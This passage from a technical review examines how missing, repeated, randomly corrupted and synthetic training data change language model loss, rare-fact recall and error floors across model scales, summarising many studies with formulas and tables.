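With the corrected constants, the model's total loss is about 2.10 nats, and removing half the text raises it by 2 percent. But even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.82 nats, and removing half the text raises the remaining 0.28 or so by about 14 percent. The increase in loss shrinks with scale even if the missing share stays the same. With 2.6 trillion tokens, removing one percent of the text raises the loss by about 0.0002 nats, and removing half raises it by 0.017.

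A larger model can also compensate for missing text. Under the same law, a model with about 33 billion parameters trained on the remaining 130 billion tokens would match the 13-billion-parameter model trained on all 260 billion. But extra parameters can remove at most the smaller model's size penalty of 0.146 nats. If more than about 86 percent of the text is missing, the data penalty rises by more than that, and no model is large enough to make up the difference. These figures are rough because the law treats the two penalties as independent. *Skaling* lets them interact, and its law had smaller errors in most of its tests.

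### Reading the same text again

A developer who can't find more text can train on the same text in several passes, called epochs. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on repeated text and worked out how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. If that also holds for the 13-billion-parameter model, reading the surviving 130 billion tokens twice would be worth 243 to 263 billion fresh tokens. Removing half the corpus would then raise the loss by at most 0.0035 nats, rather than 0.040.

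In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text. In their formula, each further epoch adds less than the one before, so a repeated dataset can only match a limited amount of fresh text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) gives that limit as (1 + R*)U, where U is the number of distinct tokens and R* is a fitted constant that describes how slowly repeats become less useful.

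That formula implies that extra epochs never do harm. Yet in about a quarter of the cases where Chai and Xiong could make the comparison, the model ended up with a higher loss than after a single epoch on the same text. They therefore use a different law, with a penalty of the kind that Lovelace and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, also use. The extra loss compared with the same amount of fresh text grows almost in proportion to

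z = (R − 1)N/U,

where R is the number of epochs and N is the number of parameters. For a fixed amount of distinct text, repetition therefore hurts a larger model more. With one billion distinct tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the distinct text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4 on web text. The type of text matters as well. Computer code, which is more predictable than prose, tolerated fewer repeats, while a model trained on books showed no harm after 16 epochs.

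A different training recipe may remove some of this disadvantage for large models. Chai and Xiong didn't use weight decay, a common technique that keeps a model's parameters small. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tuned weight decay for a corpus of 200 million tokens, and their loss then fell steadily as the model grew. They also trained several models and combined their predictions. With unlimited computing, their best method would need 5.17 times less text than their baseline. A developer who switched from the baseline to this method could lose four fifths of the corpus at random and still do as well, though training would take much more computing. From their fitted scaling laws, they predict that the advantage persists for larger corpora.

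### Facts that few documents mention

The average loss does not show what happens to rare facts. If a corpus loses half its documents at random, a fact that appears in ten documents has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of disappearing, but a fact that appears in only one has a 1 in 2 chance. Most facts are rare in web text.

Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. Models were more accurate when there were more such documents, and the study found both correlational and causal evidence for this. Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that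 Kandpal and colleagues found that, within one family of models, each tenfold increase in model size raised accuracy on rare facts by about the same number of percentage points.

Larger models often train on more text, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. *Neurograf v1* (2026) avoids this problem with five Romanian-language models of 160 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. On a general-knowledge quiz, scores rose by about 19.6 percentage points with a tenfold increase in size, and the largest model answered 65 percent of the questions correctly.

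Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references existed and had the right details. For the 16 models in their main analysis, which had 1 to 405 billion parameters, the quality of the references followed

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ).

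Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Together, P and S explained 60 percent of the variation in quality.

Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores more facts than it can keep separate, so the others interfere when it recalls one. More mentions of a fact strengthen it, and more parameters reduce the interference. Near the middle of the curve, a tenfold larger model in the Llama family scored about 0.22 higher, while a topic with ten times as many works scored about 0.08 higher. At those rates, a tenfold larger model makes up for a topic having about 600 times fewer works. This probably exaggerates how much size helps with any single fact, because new works on a topic mostly add facts instead of repeating old ones, and because each model could supply the references it recalled best.

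### How many times must a model see a fact?

Experimenters can control the number of exposures by planting invented facts. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters improved steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

However, a small model may fail to learn a fact even after many more exposures than that. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies made up 20 percent of the training data, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of them, even after about 3,000 exposures to each one. Recall rose rapidly once the biographies' share of the data passed a threshold.

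Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. A small model reduces its average loss most by learning patterns that are common in web text, so a fact is worth storing only if it comes up often enough to reduce the loss more than another web pattern would. Larger models have already captured the most useful patterns, so rarer facts become worth storing. In their experiments, the threshold frequency was inversely proportional to the model's size raised to the power 1.15. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts about 14 times as rare.

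This threshold is a share of the training data, so the effect of scaling depends on whether a fact's share or its count stays fixed as the corpus grows. If the share stays fixed, each tenfold increase in model size lets the model learn many more facts. If the count stays fixed and the corpus grows in proportion to the model, the same increase cuts the fact's share to a tenth. That cancels most of the gain, and the number of mentions needed to learn the fact falls by only about 30 percent. This estimate extends a result from small models and assumes that the threshold doesn't depend on the length of training.

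Experiments with larger models also show these opposing effects. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating each between 1 and 256 times. A model with 8 billion parameters memorised texts after fewer copies than one with 1 billion. But for the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less of the inserted text when trained on the larger corpus. When the researchers inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had forgotten them.

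*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) also suggests that larger models need fewer exposures. It measures how often a pair such as a country and its largest city must appear together before a simple linear formula describes how the model links them. Models with 6 and 7 billion parameters needed far fewer appearances than one with 1 billion, though three models are too few to be conclusive.

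Deleting some facts from the training data can make a small model learn more, because it has to see a fact often to learn it. Gu and colleagues' model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the 1.28 million biographies in its training data. When they discarded half the biographies at random and repeated the rest more often to fill the space, accuracy rose to 37 percent. Accuracy stayed near zero when they discarded only 37.5 percent, because each remaining biography still appeared too rarely.

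Repetition can't replace every kind of missing example. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), models that had seen facts in too few contexts failed to recall them in unfamiliar ones. Networks with 1, 4 and 10 layers all failed this way. A larger model learned faster but didn't make up for the missing variety.

### When a developer removes a subject

Developers sometimes remove a subject from the training text so that a model can't help people misuse that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on a corpus without certain kinds of biology. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of documents in the main stage of training and 9 percent in the final stage. They repeated a little of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered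 model, 550 billion. Any difference in knowledge therefore came from the missing subject, not from less training.

On the standard multiple-choice test of the subject, always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent right, while random guessing gets 25 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the other options, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model. Their scores on unrelated subjects showed no apparent drop.

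O'Brien and colleagues also added false documents about the subject to the final stage of training. They found no convincing evidence that this suppressed the knowledge more than filtering did. They suspect that the documents, which a language model had written one at a time, didn't form a coherent false account, and that they taught the model being trained enough of the subject's vocabulary to help it guess. The result suggests that false text can still carry useful information about a subject, though the experiment isn't a clean test of false data against missing data.

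In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how the effect of filtering changes with scale. They removed medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. One method removed whole documents and another removed individual medical tokens. They compared each filtered model with unfiltered models that predicted medical text equally well.

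Filtered models got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered models, so the gap widened with scale. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. After document removal, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did not get noticeably worse at other subjects.

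In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) studied why the gap widens. They trained models on chess games written as sequences of moves. The text included every move, but the models got no feedback on predicting some or all of the replies to check. They then compared models that were equally good at predicting everything else.

Let o₁ be the odds that a model trained on all the replies chooses a legal way out of check instead of one that leaves the king exposed. Let o₀ be the same odds for a model trained on none of them. For a model trained on a fraction f of the replies, they propose

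odds = f·o₁ + (1 − f)·o₀.

The second term represents what the model learns from the rest of the data. The formula fitted the chess results closely, and it also worked for 7-billion-parameter models trained on only 30 percent of the passages naming a country's capital. It was less accurate for several other skills unless Marosi and Antal fitted extra constants.

As the chess models improved in general, o₀ fell from about 13 percent of o₁ to about 1.4 percent. The rest of the data still helped, but its contribution grew much more slowly than that of direct training. Keeping a few examples can matter a great deal because, by the formula, a model that keeps a tenth of them always has at least a tenth of the fully trained model's odds. A model with no examples has no such minimum, so its relative disadvantage can keep growing.

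Marosi and Antal also measured how much better a model had to become at everything else before it reached a given level of skill at escaping check. Keeping only a tenth of the replies delayed that point by 0.29 to 0.49 nats in models from 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters, and the delay barely changed with size. Removing the same number of moves at random caused no delay.

### Can a model work out what is missing?

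*Rewriting History* (2025) added and removed documents about chosen facts, and found that removing the documents that state a fact doesn't always stop a model from learning it. A filter may also miss fragments of the text it is meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, picked up basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted it.

A model can sometimes infer a fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. Models succeeded at a range of such tasks, but not reliably, and smaller models had particular trouble with complicated patterns.

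*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reports less encouraging results. The experiments tested whether models could combine separate facts from training into a new one. The models were much worse at this than at combining the same facts when both appeared in the question. Both studies used models that are now old, so their results are better evidence about the effect of size than about what the best current models can infer.

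The same ability might also help against false data. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes experiments in which models learned more from sources that other training data had shown to be reliable than from sources it had contradicted. This works only if the model can tell the sources apart.

The chess experiments show which parts of a missing skill a model can learn from the rest of its data. Marosi and Antal trained some models only on games in which nobody ever gave check. When these models first met a check, they ranked the human player's move highest among the legal replies in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for fully trained models. The games without check had taught the models what a good move looks like, and they could apply this when replying to a check.

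The rule that a player must escape check carried over less well. A model with 64 million parameters, trained without any replies to check, gave 48 percent of its probability to moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, compared with 2 percent for a fully trained model. To test whether models had learned anything about the rule, Marosi and Antal used pairs of positions in which the same two moves swapped between legal and illegal. Models trained on games without checks preferred the legal move in both positions in 65 percent of pairs at 9.7 million parameters and 78 percent at 163 million. Fully trained models did so in 93 to 97 percent of pairs, so increasing model size closed part of the gap.

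A notation for molecules marks the two ends of a ring of atoms with matching digits, and learning to close a ring is mostly learning this arbitrary convention. A model never trained on the closing digits gave the correct one a probability of only 0.0004. Nothing else in the data showed that a digit belonged there.

Scale therefore makes up for text lost at random, and it helps with rare facts as long as their share of the data doesn't shrink too fast. It can also help a model learn part of a missing subject from related text, although the gap between that model and one trained on the subject widens as both grow. It can't recover a fact that is unconnected to anything else in the data. If the only record of someone's birthplace is missing and 100 towns are equally likely, a model of any size has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing correctly.

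## Language models trained on randomly corrupted text

Web text contains many accidental errors, such as broken formatting, stray codes and misspelt words. Nobody chooses these errors to mislead a model, so they tend to favour many different wrong predictions rather than one. Researchers imitate them by replacing some tokens in clean text. By using random tokens in one experiment and blanks in another, they can compare contaminated data with missing data almost directly.

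### Blanks and random tokens

Yang (2025), in *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law*, made this comparison by fine-tuning language models (training existing models further on new text). Yang fine-tuned GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters on short children's stories, and Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles. But the experiments with noise used only the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model and the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, so they test the effect of more data but not of larger models.

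Yang split each training set into four equal parts and corrupted a larger share of tokens in each successive part. The smallest dataset was the first part alone, and each larger dataset added the next part, so the corrupted share grew with the dataset. The same might happen to a developer who has to accept worse text to get more of it. In some runs Yang replaced the tokens with a special mask symbol, and in others with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

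Masked tokens count as missing data only if training leaves their positions out of the loss. In Yang's analysis, the model has to predict the mask in place of the real token, so masking is also a form of contamination, although the false token is always the same and easy to recognise.

The table shows how many nats higher the loss was than after training on the same amount of clean text. The datasets grew from 500,000 to 2 million stories for GPT-2, and from 4 million to 16 million tokens for Pythia.

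| Model and noise | Corrupted share, smallest to largest dataset | Extra loss, smallest dataset | Extra loss, largest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, masks | 5% to 12.5% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2, masks | 10% to 20% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2, random tokens | 10% to 20% | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, masks | 5% to 20% | 1.27 | 1.07 |
| Pythia, random tokens | 5% to 20% | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| Pythia, masks | 5% to 42.5% | 1.17 | 1.37 |
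| Pythia, random tokens | 5% to 42.5% | 1.18 | 1.34 |

Masks harmed GPT-2 more than random tokens did at every dataset size, but for Pythia neither was consistently worse. Differences this small may be due to chance. Both Pythia schedules begin with the same 5 percent of corrupted tokens, so their results for the smallest dataset should match, yet they differ by 0.10 nats for masks and 0.07 for random tokens. Corrupting 5 percent of tokens increased Pythia's loss by more than a nat, but raising the share to 42.5 percent added only about 0.2 nats, so something other than the corrupted share probably caused most of the damage.

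Yang's theory predicts that random noise adds an error proportional to the corrupted share divided by the size of the dataset. If the share stayed constant, the harm would shrink towards zero as the dataset grew. The GPT-2 results give this some support. Masking an average of 10 percent of tokens added 0.29 nats with 500,000 stories and 0.17 with 1.5 million, although the masks were less evenly spread in the larger dataset.

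However, the theory is about squared error and assumes that the noise averages out to zero. Masks don't average out, because they all push the model's predictions towards the same symbol. Under a language model's usual loss, even evenly spread random tokens leave an error floor.

### The cost of expecting noise

Suppose that a share e of the tokens a model learns to predict are random. A model that learned this perfectly would set aside a share e of its probability for random tokens. On clean text, it would give the correct token only about 1 − e times the probability it should, which raises its loss by nearly

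ln(1/(1 − e)).

This added loss is 0.105 nats if 10 percent of the targets are random and 0.69 nats if half are. More data and more parameters can't reduce it, because even a perfect model of the noisy text would have it.

An experiment in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) fits this formula well. Peng and Jin trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters from scratch on about 9 billion tokens of web text. They replaced some of the tokens the model had to predict with random ones, but left the preceding text clean. They kept the number of training steps the same.

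| Share of targets replaced | Measured extra loss on clean text | ln(1/(1 − e)) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 0.111 | 0.095 |
| 23.1% | 0.300 | 0.262 |
| 33.3% | 0.481 | 0.405 |
| 50% | 0.788 | 0.693 |

The formula accounts for 84 to 88 percent of the measured increase. Part of the rest comes from having fewer correct targets. In another run with half the targets wrong, Peng and Jin trained on twice as many tokens, so that the model saw as many correct targets as in clean training. This lowered the loss by only about 0.06 nats. Losing half the correct targets therefore seems to do less than a tenth of the harm of replacing them with wrong ones. The comparison is rough because the longer run also used batches twelve times as large, after training on text this noisy had failed to converge with ordinary batches.

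A developer who knows that the wrong tokens are spread evenly can remove most of this floor by subtracting the expected noise from every predicted probability and rescaling. This correction is often unnecessary, because the noise takes probability from the correct token but gives very little to any particular wrong one, so the model's top choice rarely changes. This matches the earlier result that random label flips don't change which rule is best. But if half of a model's training targets were random and it sampled from its probabilities, as chatbots usually do, it would produce a random token about half the time.

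Peng and Jin's image experiments show the same difference between choosing and sampling. They used small pictures in ten classes and gave half of them wrong labels. The accuracy of a classifier, which picks the most likely class, fell from 95 to 85 percent. When an image generator was told which class to draw, the share of its pictures showing that class fell from 94 to 41 percent. Even a generator that imitated its training data perfectly would have produced the requested class only half the time.

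The noise in the language experiment was easier to tolerate than many real errors because Peng and Jin drew new random tokens every time the model saw a passage, which happened about 33 times. With half the targets wrong, the model saw the correct target at each position about 16 times, while the wrong ones kept changing. A typo in a real corpus stays the same on every pass, so a large model may memorise it.

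Real errors can also be systematic rather than random. Peng and Jin tested this on the ten-class pictures by making every wrong label the class that follows the true one in the list. With a third of the labels wrong, the classifier's accuracy was 88 percent, about the same as the 89 percent with random errors. With half wrong, when each class's false label was as common as its true one, accuracy was 41 percent, compared with 85 percent with random errors.

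### A scaling law for data quality

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add data quality to the pretraining law from the first section:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

Q is 1 for clean data and falls as corruption increases. In the experiments, Q is the share of text samples without added noise, so corrupting 10 percent of samples makes Q 0.9. The exponent γ determines how strongly Q affects the loss.

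The law comes from the idea of effective sample size. If D tokens of quality Q are worth D·g(Q) clean tokens, the data penalty becomes B/(D·g(Q))^β. Subramanyam and colleagues assume that g(Q) is roughly Q^k, which makes the penalty B/(D^β Q^(βk)), so γ = βk. In theory, k = 1 for measurements with added Gaussian noise. For random label flips, Subramanyam and colleagues suggest k = 2, although k = 4 is more accurate when few labels are wrong.

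To fit the law, they trained a small language model with 8 layers on about 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of web text. They corrupted up to half of the samples by swapping half the tokens in each for random ones. They also trained a translation model with about 133 million parameters on 500,000 to 2 million sentence pairs. For this model, they replaced half the tokens in each corrupted sample with the symbol normally used to pad short sentences, effectively blanking them out. They ran every combination of data size and quality three times but never varied the size of either model, so the experiments can't show whether larger models tolerate more corruption.

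| Task | β | γ | k = γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, random tokens | 0.396 | 0.401 | 1.01 |
| Translation, blanks | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.69 |

Subramanyam and colleagues conclude from the low values of γ that models are more robust than theory predicts, since theory suggests an exponent of at least 1. But the theoretical exponent describes the effective sample size, so it should be compared with k instead. For language modelling, k is almost exactly 1, so corrupting a sample had about the same effect as deleting it.

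Under the fitted law, the language model trained on a billion tokens has a data penalty of 0.390 nats. Corrupting 10 percent of the samples multiplies this penalty by 0.9^(−0.401), an increase of 0.0168 nats. Deleting 10 percent multiplies it by 0.9^(−0.396), an increase of 0.0166 nats. The measured increase from corruption was 0.017 nats.

Corruption and deletion appear equally harmful only when measured in whole samples. Each corrupted sample kept half of its original tokens, but the random tokens cancelled the value of the genuine ones, so corrupting 5 percent of all tokens did as much harm as deleting 10 percent.

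In translation, blanks did less harm than false tokens. With k = 0.69, corrupting 10 percent of the samples leaves an effective sample size of 93 percent, so a sample with half its tokens blanked still contributed about 30 percent as much as a clean one. This would be expected if gaps are easier to learn from than false tokens, but Yang found the opposite with GPT-2. The tasks and models differ too much to say which result is more typical.

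Subramanyam and colleagues also tested their trained language models on text from another source. They refitted the law to the new losses, and k was 0.86 instead of 1.01. The law therefore describes both sets of losses, but only with different constants. They didn't use the original constants to predict the new losses, which would have been a harder test.

We can't use the law to test whether corruption creates an error floor, because its form rules one out. For any Q above zero, the term B/(D^β Q^γ) shrinks to zero as D grows, so the fitted curve would have no floor due to corruption even if the measured losses leveled off. The measured losses themselves are better evidence, and the table shows how much higher they are when half of the samples are corrupted.

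| Training tokens | Measured extra loss | Extra loss under the fitted law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.298 | 0.310 |
| 1 billion | 0.129 | 0.125 |
| 10 billion | 0.087 | 0.050 |

The harm shrank with more data, but by the last step it was shrinking much more slowly than the law predicts. A curve that levels off at about 0.07 nats passes through all three points, but such a curve has three adjustable constants and can fit almost any three falling values, so the fit isn't strong evidence for a floor.

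If there is a floor, the model's limited size is a more likely cause than the higher loss from assigning probability to random words, described above. A small model that uses some of its capacity to handle noise has less left for ordinary text. Assigning probability to random words is probably not the cause, because half the samples were entirely clean and the first few tokens are usually enough to identify whether a sample contains random words. If model size is the cause, a larger model would have a lower floor, but testing this would require repeating the experiment at several model sizes.

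### When noise makes training fail

Random tokens can also make training diverge, which means that the loss climbs and does not come back down. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds, and no run on clean text diverged at any model size.

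The type of noise mattered a great deal. In a 540-million-parameter model trained on data with 55 percent noise, divergence was more common when the noise was drawn from a few tokens than from the whole vocabulary. Inserting noise between real tokens was worse than overwriting them. Whether the noise tokens were common or rare in ordinary text made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier study, which drew its noise from the whole vocabulary, found no divergence.

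The tests of model size used the most disruptive combination, inserting tokens from a set of five. Real noise can look a little like this, since strings of computer code often use only digits and a few letters, but these tests still represent an unusually bad case.

Among models ranging from 472 million to 5.2 billion parameters, larger ones diverged more often at the same share of noise, mainly because they were deeper. Widening a 10-layer model from 542 million to 3.4 billion parameters had little effect, whereas adding layers to a model of fixed width made it much less stable. The deepest model, with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters, diverged in 3 of 20 runs with only 5 percent noise.

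In this respect, scaling up makes a model less tolerant of contamination. Random deletion has no obvious equivalent, because the remaining text is ordinary text. But divergence may be fairly easy to prevent. It followed unusually large values in attention, the part of the model that determines how much each earlier token influences the current prediction. QK-layernorm, a standard technique, keeps these values small. When Zhang and colleagues added it to the 540-million-parameter model, no run diverged, even with 70 percent noise, which had made every run diverge without it. They didn't report the same test for their deepest models.

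The size of the attention values also helps a developer find the cause of a failure. Noisy data caused divergence once the largest values early in training passed about 1,800, while an excessive learning rate, which changes the parameters too much at each training step, caused it only above about 4,000. These thresholds held for several model sizes and for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Mixture-of-experts models diverged about as often as ordinary ones.

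Even among the runs that didn't diverge, more noise led to a higher loss on clean tokens.

### Wrong labels in fine-tuning and image recognition

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares three language models of very different sizes on three tasks. In one set of experiments, up to 40 percent of the training examples had a wrong answer. For sentiment classification, the wrong answers were swapped labels ("positive" for "negative" and vice versa). For question answering and translation, they were answers or translations from other examples. The table shows each model's score after fine-tuning on clean data and on data with 40 percent wrong answers.

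| Model | Sentiment (accuracy) | Question answering (F1) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 91.3 → 75.5 | 35.5 → 31.6 | 5.1 → 1.8 |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 94.4 → 57.7 | 68.0 → 49.7 | 44.8 → 42.7 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 94.1 → 85.1 | 85.7 → 73.9 | 52.0 → 50.4 |

F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference. Losses did not rise or fall steadily with model size. The largest model lost the least on sentiment and translation, but the smallest lost the least on question answering, where it started from a much lower score. The middle model lost the most on two of the three tasks.

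The models also differed in more than size. They come from different developers, and the experimenters adjusted all of GPT-2's parameters but trained only small added components for the other two. Some scores look erratic. Llama-2's question-answering score was 52.2 with 30 percent wrong answers and 73.9 with 40 percent, so a single run may be a poor measure of the effect of noise.

The experiments showed more clearly that errors in the answers did far more harm than errors in the inputs. When the experimenters added typing or grammar mistakes to the inputs of 40 percent of the examples but kept the answers correct, most scores hardly changed. On sentiment, for example, Llama-2 scored 94.1 with typing mistakes and 93.8 with grammar mistakes.

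Peng and Jin trained an image classifier with 86 million parameters on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. When half the labels were wrong, accuracy after 300 epochs fell from 73.8 to 71.1 percent, a small loss for so much corruption. They also trained on the corrupted data for 600 epochs, so that the classifier would see as many correct labels as the clean model had in 300. The extra computing more than made up for the loss, raising accuracy to 74.8 percent.

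Smaller versions of ImageNet suffered much more, even with the extra training.

| Dataset | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy, half the labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | 62.3% | 50.8% |
| 100 classes | 64.5% | 45.9% |
| 1,000 classes | 73.8% | 74.8% |

Peng and Jin attribute this to the larger amount of correct data in the full dataset. But the number of classes also changed, and when random errors are spread over more classes, the correct label outnumbers each wrong one by more. With half the labels wrong, any particular wrong label makes up about 5.6 percent of a class's labels if there are ten classes, and 0.05 percent if there are a thousand. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because the 100-class version lost more accuracy than the 10-class version. The amount of data probably does matter, but a cleaner test would vary the number of pictures while keeping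 the classes the same.

### Synthetic warm-up and source labels

Developers can't remove every error from a web corpus, so some researchers have tried to make models more tolerant of the errors that remain. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) first train a model briefly on artificial sequences, which they generate with 1,000 small neural networks with random parameters. The sequences look like noise, but each token depends on earlier ones, so there are patterns to learn. They then train the model on web text in which random tokens replace some entire sequences.

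The warm-up for a model with one billion parameters used 65 million tokens, about 4 percent as many as the training that followed. When 15 percent of the sequences were random, the model then needed 49 percent fewer tokens of web text to match the final loss of a model without the warm-up.

Some of this gain is unrelated to noise, because the warm-up also helped when the web text was clean. Scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, can separate the two effects. The scores are perplexities (exponentiated losses), so lower is better.

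| | Clean text | 15% random sequences | Harm from noise, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up | 113.7 | 159.7 | 0.34 |
| Warm-up | 76.5 | 94.2 | 0.21 |

On this test, the warm-up reduced the harm from noise by about 40 percent and also improved the model in general. In a smaller model with 160 million parameters, it lowered the loss by 0.026 nats on clean text and by 0.052 nats with 50 percent noise, the highest level, so about half of the benefit at that level was present without any noise.

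The benefit seems to come from the patterns in the artificial sequences. A warm-up on completely random tokens had little effect, and neither did one on sequences that copied only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples. In the billion-parameter model, an equally long warm-up on ordinary web text lowered the loss only slightly.

Guo and colleagues also examined the models' attention. Without the warm-up, a model learned to rely more and more on random tokens when predicting other random tokens, which can't help because they are unrelated. Warmed-up models did this even more at first, but soon did it less. So the warm-up seems to help a model learn to ignore noise faster once it trains on noisy text, rather than teaching it to do so in advance.

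The method also helped with natural noise. When Guo and colleagues divided a web corpus into cleaner and noisier parts, the gain was larger on the noisier part. But all their training runs were short. They trained the billion-parameter model on only about 1.6 billion tokens of web text, compared with about 20 billion under the usual rule. The benefit may shrink with longer training, though the smaller model still benefited when they doubled its training.

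Another option is to label each document with its source. Guo and colleagues cite experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in which noise cut the amount of knowledge a model could store by up to a factor of 20. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that models stored considerably more when each document began with the name of the website it came from, such as wikipedia.org.

A label naming the source lets a model learn to expect errors from some sources and not others, so it doesn't have to reserve probability for noise when it reads a reliable one. This works only if some sources contain more errors than others. If the errors are spread evenly, as in Peng and Jin's language experiment, the label doesn't help the model tell which tokens are wrong.

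## Training data partly drawn from the wrong source

Errors from one bad source tend to push a model in the same direction, unlike random errors, which mostly push it in different directions. If a language model that gets many dates wrong wrote one percent of a corpus, collecting more text from the same web brings in more of the same mistakes. This consistent push creates an error floor even if nobody planned it, though the floor can be so low that a developer never has enough data to reach it. Researchers call text or images made by a model synthetic data, and the damage from training on them model collapse.

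### How one percent of bad examples stops the improvement

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a linear regression whose training data come from two sources. Most examples follow the true rule, in which the response is w·x plus noise with variance σ², where x is a list of d inputs and w is the list of their coefficients. The remaining share p follows a shifted rule with coefficients w + δ. The learner can't tell the sources apart, and only its error on the true rule counts.

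Suppose the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared difference between the two rules' predictions is then the squared length of δ, written c². With plentiful data, least squares chooses the coefficients v that minimise

(1 − p)|v − w|² + p|v − (w + δ)|².

The minimum is at v = w + pδ, a weighted average of the two rules. Its predictions are off by p times the shift, so the average squared error is p²c². With the ordinary random error added, the result for n much larger than d is

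error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c².

When σ = c = 1, the two rules typically disagree by about as much as the noise. With p = 1 percent and 100 inputs, the floor is 0.0001, and the random error falls to that level at one million examples. The table compares this with deleting one percent of the examples at random.

| Examples | Error, 1% from the wrong source | Error, 1% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0103 | 0.0102 |
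| 100,000 | 0.00111 | 0.00101 |
| 1 million | 0.000201 | 0.000101 |
| 10 million | 0.000110 | 0.0000101 |
| 100 million | 0.000101 | 0.0000010 |

Up to 100,000 examples, whether the one percent is wrong or missing makes little difference to the error. Going from one million to 100 million examples halves the error with contaminated data but divides it by 100 with missing data.

"Collapse" is a strong word here. It means that the error stops falling, in this case at a floor of one ten-thousandth of the noise variance. The random error shrinks to the size of that floor at n = σ²d/(p²c²), or 10,000 examples per coefficient. With 20 examples per coefficient, the random error would be about 0.05 of the noise variance, roughly 500 times the floor. A language model isn't a linear regression, so these ratios don't carry over directly, but they show that a floor can exist without mattering in practice.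 If 20 percent of the examples were bad, the floor would be 0.04 of the noise variance, and it would matter even at 20 examples per coefficient.

The floor is proportional to the square of p, the share of bad examples, as is the square of Huber's floor, although no adversary chose the shift here. If the number of bad examples stays fixed as the dataset grows, p shrinks and the floor falls as 1/n², faster than the random error. With 10,000 bad examples in 10 million, the floor is 0.000001, a tenth of the random error.

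### Do larger models suffer more?

Dohmatob and colleagues studied model size using a simplified neural network. It combines the d inputs into m random mixtures, called features, and learns one coefficient for each, so a larger m makes a larger model.

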